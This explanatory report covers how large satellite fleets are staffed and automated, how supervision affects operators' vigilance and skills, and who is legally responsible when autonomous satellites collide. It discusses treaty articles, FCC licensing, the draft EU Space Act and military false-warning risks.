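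The owner can also reduce the chance of so many satellites failing together. *How to Effectively Operate 100's of Satellites* (McGill, 2022) describes how Planet first tests new software on a limited number of satellites in orbit. This limits the damage from a bad update, but not from a solar storm.

### What satellite owners report

Reliable staffing figures are scarce because, as Pizzuto and Ziegler note, the size of an operations team is commercially sensitive. The table shows some of the best available.

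| Fleet | Reported staffing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iridium communications satellites, 1997 | About 43 mission planners and orbit analysts working in shifts (an estimate) | Pizzuto and Ziegler |
| Iridium, 2003, with 66 satellites | Routine planning and orbit work down by about 90 per cent, in office hours | Pizzuto and Ziegler |
| SkySat, Planet's larger imaging satellites, 2013 | 8 operators per satellite | Pizzuto and Ziegler |
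| SkySat, 2018 | 0.8 operators per satellite | Pizzuto and Ziegler |
| Dove, 2019, with hundreds of satellites | 9 engineers, when nothing unusual is happening | Choi |
| Dove, 2022, with about 200 satellites | About 30 minutes of monitoring a day, down from about 4 hours | McGill |

The SkySat ratio improved mainly because the fleet grew. Planet had 13 SkySats after its 2017 launches, so 0.8 operators per satellite means about ten people, only slightly more than the eight per satellite of 2013. They spent about three person-hours a day on manual work, or 14 minutes per satellite. Planet's Doves needed only about nine seconds of monitoring per satellite per day in 2022, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same work.

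One reason for the gap is that losing a Dove for a few days does little harm, because the fleet photographs everything daily. McGill advises concentrating on the value of the constellation rather than on each satellite. Planet's engineers take week-long turns on call for the Doves, with a daily check-in of about an hour and no real-time monitoring. They look at statistics for the whole fleet and investigate satellites that differ from the rest. If one engineer is on call at a time, that person supervises about 200 satellites. Counting all nine engineers gives one for every 22 satellites, but most of the team is doing other work, such as commissioning new satellites and writing software.

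These are Planet's own figures, and they do not show how much of the improvement came from each change. Pizzuto and Ziegler left the Dove data out of their model, partly because two of Planet's papers conflicted. Their model fits straight lines to estimates for Iridium and SkySat and projections from an unnamed satellite owner. For a planned fleet of 330 navigation satellites launched as quickly as OneWeb's internet satellites, it predicts 284 operators one year after the first launch, 146 after two years and 26 after ten. With Iridium's slower launches, the first-year figure is 63. The exact numbers deserve little confidence, because the model does not account for differences in how complex the satellites are. The pattern is plausible, however, because a fleet needs the most people when its satellites are new and its automation is least complete.

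Some owners leave the control room empty part of the time. *Lights-Out* (Böcker, Biggins and Schmeing, 2025) describes Heinrich Hertz, a German communications satellite that runs automatically outside office hours. Software carries out the planned schedule and monitors the satellite and ground equipment. If something goes wrong, it either runs a prepared procedure or sends an emergency notification. Capella Space, which ran six radar satellites at the time, says its system needs no people in normal conditions and in many abnormal ones. Neither example establishes how many satellites one operator can supervise, but both show that owners can trust software to keep watch, at least for small fleets.

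### What supervision does to people

People who still watch screens become less likely to detect a signal the longer they are on watch, as radar operators did during the Second World War. Monotonous or partly automated work causes more mental fatigue than demanding work, according to *Human Factors for Space Operators*, a 2025 paper in which Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues apply air traffic control research to satellites. The body clock also affects alertness, which in people who sleep at night is lowest between about three and five in the morning and dips again twelve hours later.

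Operators' expectations also affect whether they notice faults. *Bridging the Gap*, by Goldberg and Waltz, reviews research in which people detected more signals at times when they had been told to expect them. An operator who has not seen a real fault for a month does not expect one, and may therefore miss it. The paper also cites flight simulator studies in which pilots cross-checked their instruments less and let their minds wander when a flight was uneventful or highly automated. A colleague in the room may not prevent this complacency, because each person may assume that the other is watching.

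According to Goldberg and Waltz, people can retain basic procedures with little practice but quickly lose complex and emergency skills. Even highly trained people who have only been monitoring need time to understand an emergency, and they are more likely to make the wrong correction if they are rushed. For a satellite in low orbit, an operator who takes six minutes to understand a fault has used up most of an eight-minute pass.

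The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves people with the hardest ones. Automation also removes the routine work through which people used to learn the system and maintain their skills. An operator who takes over therefore needs more skill than before but has had less practice. As automation improves, operators take over less often, so the owner has to spend more on training them.

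Fleet size affects how much practice operators get with difficult faults. Suppose each satellite has, on average, one fault every 20 years that software cannot fix. An owner with one satellite and five operators might see no such fault during the whole mission. The example fleet of 4,000 would have 200 a year, or two or three for each of its 81 operators. That would give them all regular practice if the owner shared the faults out. But it would do little to prepare them for 200 satellites failing at once, which is the emergency that matters most to a large fleet.

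Most of this evidence comes from pilots, air traffic controllers and laboratory participants. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) calls for more research on boredom, complacency and vigilance among satellite operators because little exists. The general findings probably apply to them, since watching an uneventful screen is similar work in any control room. How strongly the findings apply is unknown, especially for on-call engineers, who aren't watching a screen. These engineers can miss a fault because it triggers no alarm or because the alarm never reaches them, as happened when a paging bug kept SpaceX's on-call operator from seeing messages about ESA's Aeolus satellite.

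### How the job changes

An operator with one satellite spends much of the day preparing and sending commands, while an operator with hundreds mainly decides what the software should do and checks what it did.

Part of an operator's job is setting goals and limits. For the Heinrich Hertz satellite, operators configure how the software reacts to each problem. Outside users book their own experiments through a web portal, and the software resolves conflicts with the main schedule, so operators don't have to process each request.

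Operators of Planet's satellites also handle problems that the software cannot resolve. The software checks the telemetry during a contact. If it finds one known fault, it runs the stored response and checks that it worked. If it finds more than one, it commands safe mode, because the combination may indicate a problem the designers did not foresee.

At Planet, operators write much of this software themselves. Choi describes a system called Autobot, which lets an operator turn a manual task into a script that runs at set intervals. This uses their experience well, because they know which faults recur and how to fix them, but it also requires programming skills that a traditional operator may not have. McGill notes that unpredictable faults interrupt this development work, so the team leaves spare time in its plans.

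Coordinating with other satellite owners is a growing part of the job, including at SpaceX, where staff contact them hundreds of times in six months. Scripts do not reduce the time and judgement needed to discuss which satellite will move.

Finally, operators audit the software. Phillip Cunio, the engineering professor interviewed by Durrett, wants decisions to be as traceable as possible so that investigators can reconstruct a mistake. If they cannot follow the reasoning, they can still examine the software's data and the result. Checking every decision would bring back the workload that automation removed, so operators have to check a sample. SpaceX reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in six months, and a random 1 per cent of those would be about 11 a day. If auditors checked that many for a month, more than 300 in all, and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer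 than 1 per cent of manoeuvres were bad. That could still mean up to about 11 bad manoeuvres a day, so auditors also need to check the cases most likely to be wrong, such as those with old tracking data.

### Keeping operators ready

Owners can protect operators' skills and attention in several ways, but few have been measured with satellite operators. The best operational evidence is for automatic fault responses like Planet's, which reduce operators' workload but do not protect their skills. Evidence for the other methods comes mainly from aviation, medicine and the military.

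Simulator practice has the strongest case. Research on skill retention supports spreading practice over time and repeating emergency tasks even after operators first get them right, and Goldberg and Waltz recommend cheap simulators for this. Drills also make operators more likely to expect problems. Hitomi's staff had rehearsed only launch day and normal operations, which did not resemble the fault that destroyed the telescope. An owner with a large fleet should rehearse a failure of hundreds of satellites, including deciding which to save first. But a simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of, so operators also need practice diagnosing ambiguous readings.

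Deliberate manual operation keeps operators familiar with the real satellite. Pilots do this by flying by hand for part of a flight. Satellite operators could similarly plan a pass or an orbit correction without help, but a mistyped command can do lasting damage to a live satellite. It is safer for them to work out a plan or diagnosis before seeing the software's answer, then compare the two without sending any commands. This practises decision-making, which matters more than typing commands. Goldberg and Waltz cite research suggesting that automation may weaken pilots' navigation decisions even where it helps them control the aircraft.

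Another practice from aviation is crew resource management, which trains teams to share information, divide work, cross-check each other and challenge senior colleagues. NASA first named it cockpit resource management in 1979, two years after two airliners collided at Tenerife, and regulators later required airlines to provide the training. Goldberg and Waltz want satellite operators to have it too. They report that NASA's team for assessing close approaches has had related training but that satellite operators have no standard course, and they recommend studying working operators before designing one.

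The case for teamwork training is reasonable but not proven. One example used to support it is the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, but better teamwork in a control room would not have corrected the inaccurate forecast that the satellites would miss each other by 580 metres. Hitomi is a better example, because a colleague asked an operator to run the simulator without saying that the new thruster settings needed checking. The training would also need adapting for an engineer on call alone at home, whose team consists of the specialists they can telephone.

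Stilwell and colleagues propose that organisations manage fatigue as a risk rather than treat it as an individual weakness. They warn that general limits on working hours tend to become box-ticking, and recommend learning from air traffic control, which has a similar mix of quiet and busy periods. They also want a reporting system that does not punish people for admitting mistakes. These measures make sense for any control room with night shifts.

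Planet's experience suggests that software can do at least some of the round-the-clock collision monitoring that Stilwell and colleagues assume people must do. Automation let the company replace SkySat's night shifts and 24-hour support with a regular working day. Where it is safe, removing a night shift prevents more fatigue than trying to manage the fatigue it causes. An engineer woken at four in the morning is still at a low point in alertness, so the software should be able to keep the satellite safe until someone is properly awake.

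AI tools that sort anomalies are the newest remedy. Military Aerospace's *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* describes a 2026 prototype from The Aerospace Corporation and Google Public Sector for fleets of hundreds or thousands of satellites. It combines telemetry, instrument status and ground network data on one screen, and looks for unusual patterns as well as readings outside fixed limits. It also suggests how the signs might be related, and operators judge the suggestions and choose the response. This is an early demonstration, and the article reports no trial with operators.

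Such a tool could raise fan-out. If it cut the attention each satellite needs from 30 minutes to 20, the theoretical limit would rise from 400 satellites to 600, and the failure of 200 satellites would create 67 hours of work instead of 100. Because real faults are rare, false alarms could use up some of that gain. The tool would also take over much of the diagnosis, which is the skill operators most need in an emergency. An owner could have operators diagnose some of the less urgent faults before seeing the tool's answer, which would keep them in practice and show how often the operators and the tool were each right.

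Another proposal, in *Using Human-Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy* by Tschan, O'Brien and Langford, is to use AI to preserve the knowledge that military satellite crews lose as people move to other jobs. A software crew member would record how experienced operators handle each task, advise newcomers and gradually take on work itself. The demonstrations used a toy problem based on Little Red Riding Hood, pictures of everyday objects and drone detection, so they provide little evidence about satellite faults. Recording how experts work is useful even without the AI, but operators who must act when the software is wrong still need practice.

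## Who is responsible for what an autonomous satellite does

Operators, programmers and regulators all affect what an autonomous satellite does, but international law holds a state responsible for it, even if a private company owns the satellite or software chose the manoeuvre. The treaties are less clear about how closely a state must supervise such a satellite, and about whose mistake counts when software causes a collision.

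### What the treaties require

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967, reprinted in United Nations, 2002) makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article IX requires states to act with due regard for one another's interests, and to consult other states before an activity if they have reason to believe it could cause harmful interference.

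Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by objects it launches. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out that the article does not explicitly require fault and that its connection with Article VI is unclear. The Liability Convention (1972) is more precise. If a satellite damages something on the ground or an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay regardless of fault. If it damages another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state must pay only if the damage was its fault or the fault of someone for whom it is responsible. The Convention does not define fault.

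A satellite can have several launching states. The term covers a state that launches an object, one that procures the launch, and one whose territory or facility is used. The United States is therefore a launching state for a foreign satellite that is launched from Florida, even if no US agency has examined its software.

### Does "continuing supervision" mean a person watching?

Article VI puts the duty of continuing supervision on the state and applies it to the activities of companies, not to individual spacecraft. The strictest reading is that somebody must watch each satellite and be able to intervene. The word "continuing" gives this some support, because it must add something to the initial authorisation. But this reading would require a human watcher only for private satellites, since the sentence on supervision does not mention government ones. Many satellites in low orbit are also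 out of contact for much of the day, and states have licensed such satellites for decades.

On the loosest reading, a state supervises enough if it attaches conditions to a licence, collects reports and can withdraw the licence. This suits large fleets such as Starlink, whose satellites make more than a thousand manoeuvres a day, too many for any regulator to review. However, a report that arrives months later comes too late to stop a satellite that is behaving dangerously, and withdrawing the licence has no effect in orbit if the satellite cannot receive commands.

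The most convincing reading of the Outer Space Treaty is that the state does not have to watch the satellite, but must be able to find out what it is doing and make the owner correct it. Automatic collision avoidance meets this standard if the owner can change the software or switch it off. AstroForge's Autonomy-1 probably does not, because it will send telemetry but accept no commands. A US review of the software before launch would count as authorisation, but the treaty also requires supervision.

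Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty does not settle who is responsible. It probably uses "control" to mean legal authority rather than a working radio link, since a dead satellite stays on its state's register even though nobody can steer it.

### Two satellites that dodge into each other

Suppose companies A and B, licensed by different states, each own a satellite that plans and carries out its own avoidance manoeuvres. The satellites' orbits cross at right angles, and both companies receive a warning four hours before the satellites are due to reach the crossing at the same moment. Three hours before the crossing, each satellite speeds up by 3 centimetres a second, which raises its orbit slightly and brings it to the crossing 0.13 seconds late, or about 1 km behind schedule. Each satellite's software has checked its burn against the other's old path and calculated a safe miss of about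 700 metres. Since both satellites are late by the same amount, they collide, though either burn alone would have prevented this.

Company A published its plan half an hour before the burn, and company B published nothing. Neither treaty expressly requires notice of a manoeuvre, so State A would have to argue that B's silence fell short of due regard, or of what careful owners normally do. The argument would be much stronger if B had breached its licence. State B could reply that A's program had data showing that B's satellite had thrusters but still assumed that it would not manoeuvre.

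Notice might not have been enough. If both companies had published their plans at the same moment, both programs could have detected the conflict and changed course again, perhaps in the same direction. The companies also needed a rule about which satellite would move. Both were arguably at fault for flying automatic systems without one, because satellite owners have known about the danger since at least 2021, when NASA and SpaceX agreed on such a rule for their own satellites.

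The software supplier may have caused the collision and still be hard to hold liable. Suppose it sold the same program to both companies, and the program always speeds up when the two directions look equally safe. Both satellites would then make the same choice every time, whereas programs that chose at random would do so only half the time. The supplier should have foreseen this and warned its customers. But states bring claims under the Convention against other states, and the supplier's home country is not a launching state merely because a company there wrote the code. The owners would have to pursue the supplier through their contracts or in national courts.

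Under the Convention, only states and persons can be at fault, not software, so State A has to identify something that a person did or failed to do, such as ignoring a test result or choosing a bad setting. If everyone took reasonable care and the flaw was hidden, the claim could fail and each owner would bear its own loss. Better testing should make collisions rarer, but it could also reduce a victim's chance of compensation.

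The licensing state would have to pay for damage caused by its company's fault, and it might be at fault itself if it licensed automatic manoeuvring without asking how the software would coordinate with others. Its own law determines whether it could recover the money from the company.

Suppose a fragment destroys a $50 million satellite belonging to a third state. If either of the first two states was at fault, the third can claim the whole sum from one of them. If A's side was 30 per cent to blame and B's 70 per cent, state A might pay the full $50 million and then recover $35 million from state B. If nobody can establish the shares of blame, states A and B each bear $25 million. The Convention provides this equal split only for damage to third states, not for damage to the two satellites that collided.

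Other owners might use fuel for years to avoid the remaining debris. They would have difficulty claiming compensation for that fuel, because the Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. The Convention also excludes damage that a launching state's satellite does to that state's own nationals, so a collision between a Starlink satellite and one of Amazon's would fall under US law.

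### Records that would settle it

In the same interview with Durrett in which he asked for traceable decisions, Phillip Cunio recommended publishing records of incidents that autonomous decisions cause in orbit, so that others can learn from them. For the two satellites, investigators would need at least these:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The warning each satellite used, with the age of the data and the source of the uncertainty figures | Whether the software acted on poor information |
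| The software version and settings, and who approved them | Whether a bad setting came from the owner or the supplier |
| Test reports and lists of known flaws | Whether anyone knew that both satellites might dodge the same way |
| The command the software chose and the thrusters' response | Whether the software or the hardware failed |
| When each company sent its plan and when the other received it | Whether the notice came in time to be useful |
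| The licence application and the regulator's questions | Whether the state examined how the software coordinates with others |

Oktenli wants each warning to include some of this information, including the age of the data, the model version and the main assumptions. Owners should also share who has accepted responsibility for moving, for what period and when the arrangement expires. In the example, a record that B had accepted responsibility for that period would make A's burn look like the mistake, even though A gave notice.

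A collision would destroy any log still on board, and a satellite with only one ground station might not be able to send the log down in three hours. It could instead send a short record through a relay before it fires its thrusters. Even at 9.6 kilobits a second, a thousand-byte record would take less than a second to send.

The owners would also have to keep the records for years, because a claim can take about three and a half years to decide, without extensions. A state has a year to present its claim through diplomatic channels, and either side can demand a claims commission only after a further year of negotiation. Appointing the commission's three members can take six months, and it then has a year to decide. The award is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. Otherwise, they need only consider it in good faith.

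Fault-based liability gives owners a reason not to publish what Cunio asks for, because an honest account of a software error could become evidence against them. Investigators could reduce this conflict by keeping safety findings separate from claims for compensation, though an owner would still have to hand over the basic data.

### What licences require

Treaties bind states, so a company's own duties come mainly from national law and its licence. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses private imaging of the Earth. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) discusses unifying this fragmented system.

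The FCC has the most direct influence on collision avoidance. The debris rules it adopted in 2020 required applicants to certify that they would assess the risk after a conjunction warning and reduce it if necessary. The suggested steps included contacting the other owner, sharing the satellite's predicted path, and changing its attitude or operations. The rules did not reserve any of these steps for a person. The FCC also sets conditions for particular fleets, such as the 400 km release height in its licence for Amazon's satellites, and receives figures on automatic manoeuvres from SpaceX every six months. In practice, the FCC supervises the policy that the software applies rather than each burn.

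Many of the standards that satellite owners follow are voluntary. The usual threshold for a manoeuvre, a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, is an industry benchmark. The law firm E+H's *Sustainability in Orbit* notes that the UN's guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space and those of the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a forum of space agencies, are also non-binding. They could still matter after a collision, because a claims commission might judge an owner's care partly by whether it followed them.

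The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would turn some of this guidance into law, but it had not been adopted by early December 2026. According to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026), the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version on 19 November by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions. The committee also backed opening negotiations with the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*. An Italian minister and the EU's space commissioner were still discussing the proposal on 3 December, and LSDI's *EU Space Act, Urso incontra Kubilius* found no agreed text or adoption date in the ministry's account.

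The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would require owners using manual collision avoidance to send the EU's collision-avoidance service their planned manoeuvres a day ahead, and owners using automatic systems to do so "as soon as possible". A day's notice would rule out the late manoeuvres that make automatic systems useful. But under the looser rule, the service would get the least warning about the satellites that react fastest, and company B might have been allowed to send its plan too late to help. The proposal is stricter about rockets that can destroy themselves automatically. Their owners would have to give regulators detailed data and validation test results.

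The member states' negotiators went further in a compromise text of 30 March 2026, the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). As E+H explains, when two manoeuvrable satellites face a serious conjunction, their owners would first have to try to agree on a response. If they failed, the EU service would recommend a manoeuvre. If one owner were not registered with the service and did not answer, the service would advise only the other owner. Any manoeuvre would have to protect crewed spacecraft, avoid creating unreasonable new risks and cut the collision probability to a tenth of the manoeuvre threshold or less.

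The duty to seek agreement would help companies A and B. Each program's burn would have met the probability requirement by its own calculation, which assumed that the other satellite would stay on its old path. The final step of the procedure is only a recommendation, and the criteria for who should move would come later, in technical standards, so E+H's description of it as the first binding "rules of the road" for orbit in EU law is generous. It is also unclear how two programs would negotiate when a warning arrives half an hour before the encounter.

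The text of the EU Space Act could still change. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) reported that every member state was keeping a scrutiny reservation, so none had yet committed to the text. An earlier paper from the Council of the EU (2025) records that governments asked how the Act would affect their liability under the Outer Space Treaty. The question matters because a state could be liable for a collision after its company followed the EU service's advice. According to UNN's *US opposed the EU’s new space law* (2026), about a dozen US officials also met EU negotiators on 19 November to oppose the proposal, particularly its rules for foreign satellites.

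### Military satellites

Article VI also makes states responsible for their military satellites, but the most serious mistake such a satellite can make may be a false warning rather than a collision. If warning satellites checked 100 regions for missile launches every minute, and the software wrongly reported an attack once in a million checks, there would be about 53 false warnings a year. Most years have no real attacks. A gamma-ray telescope with the same error rate would lose a few minutes of observing each week, but a military commander who received a false warning might have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

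In September 1983 Soviet warning satellites reported five approaching US missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be false, partly because ground radars had not confirmed it and a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov could recognize the error because he had information that the software did not use.

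The main US policy on human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It exempts unarmed platforms, so it may not cover a satellite that only detects and reports targets, even though a commander's judgement could depend heavily on its reports.
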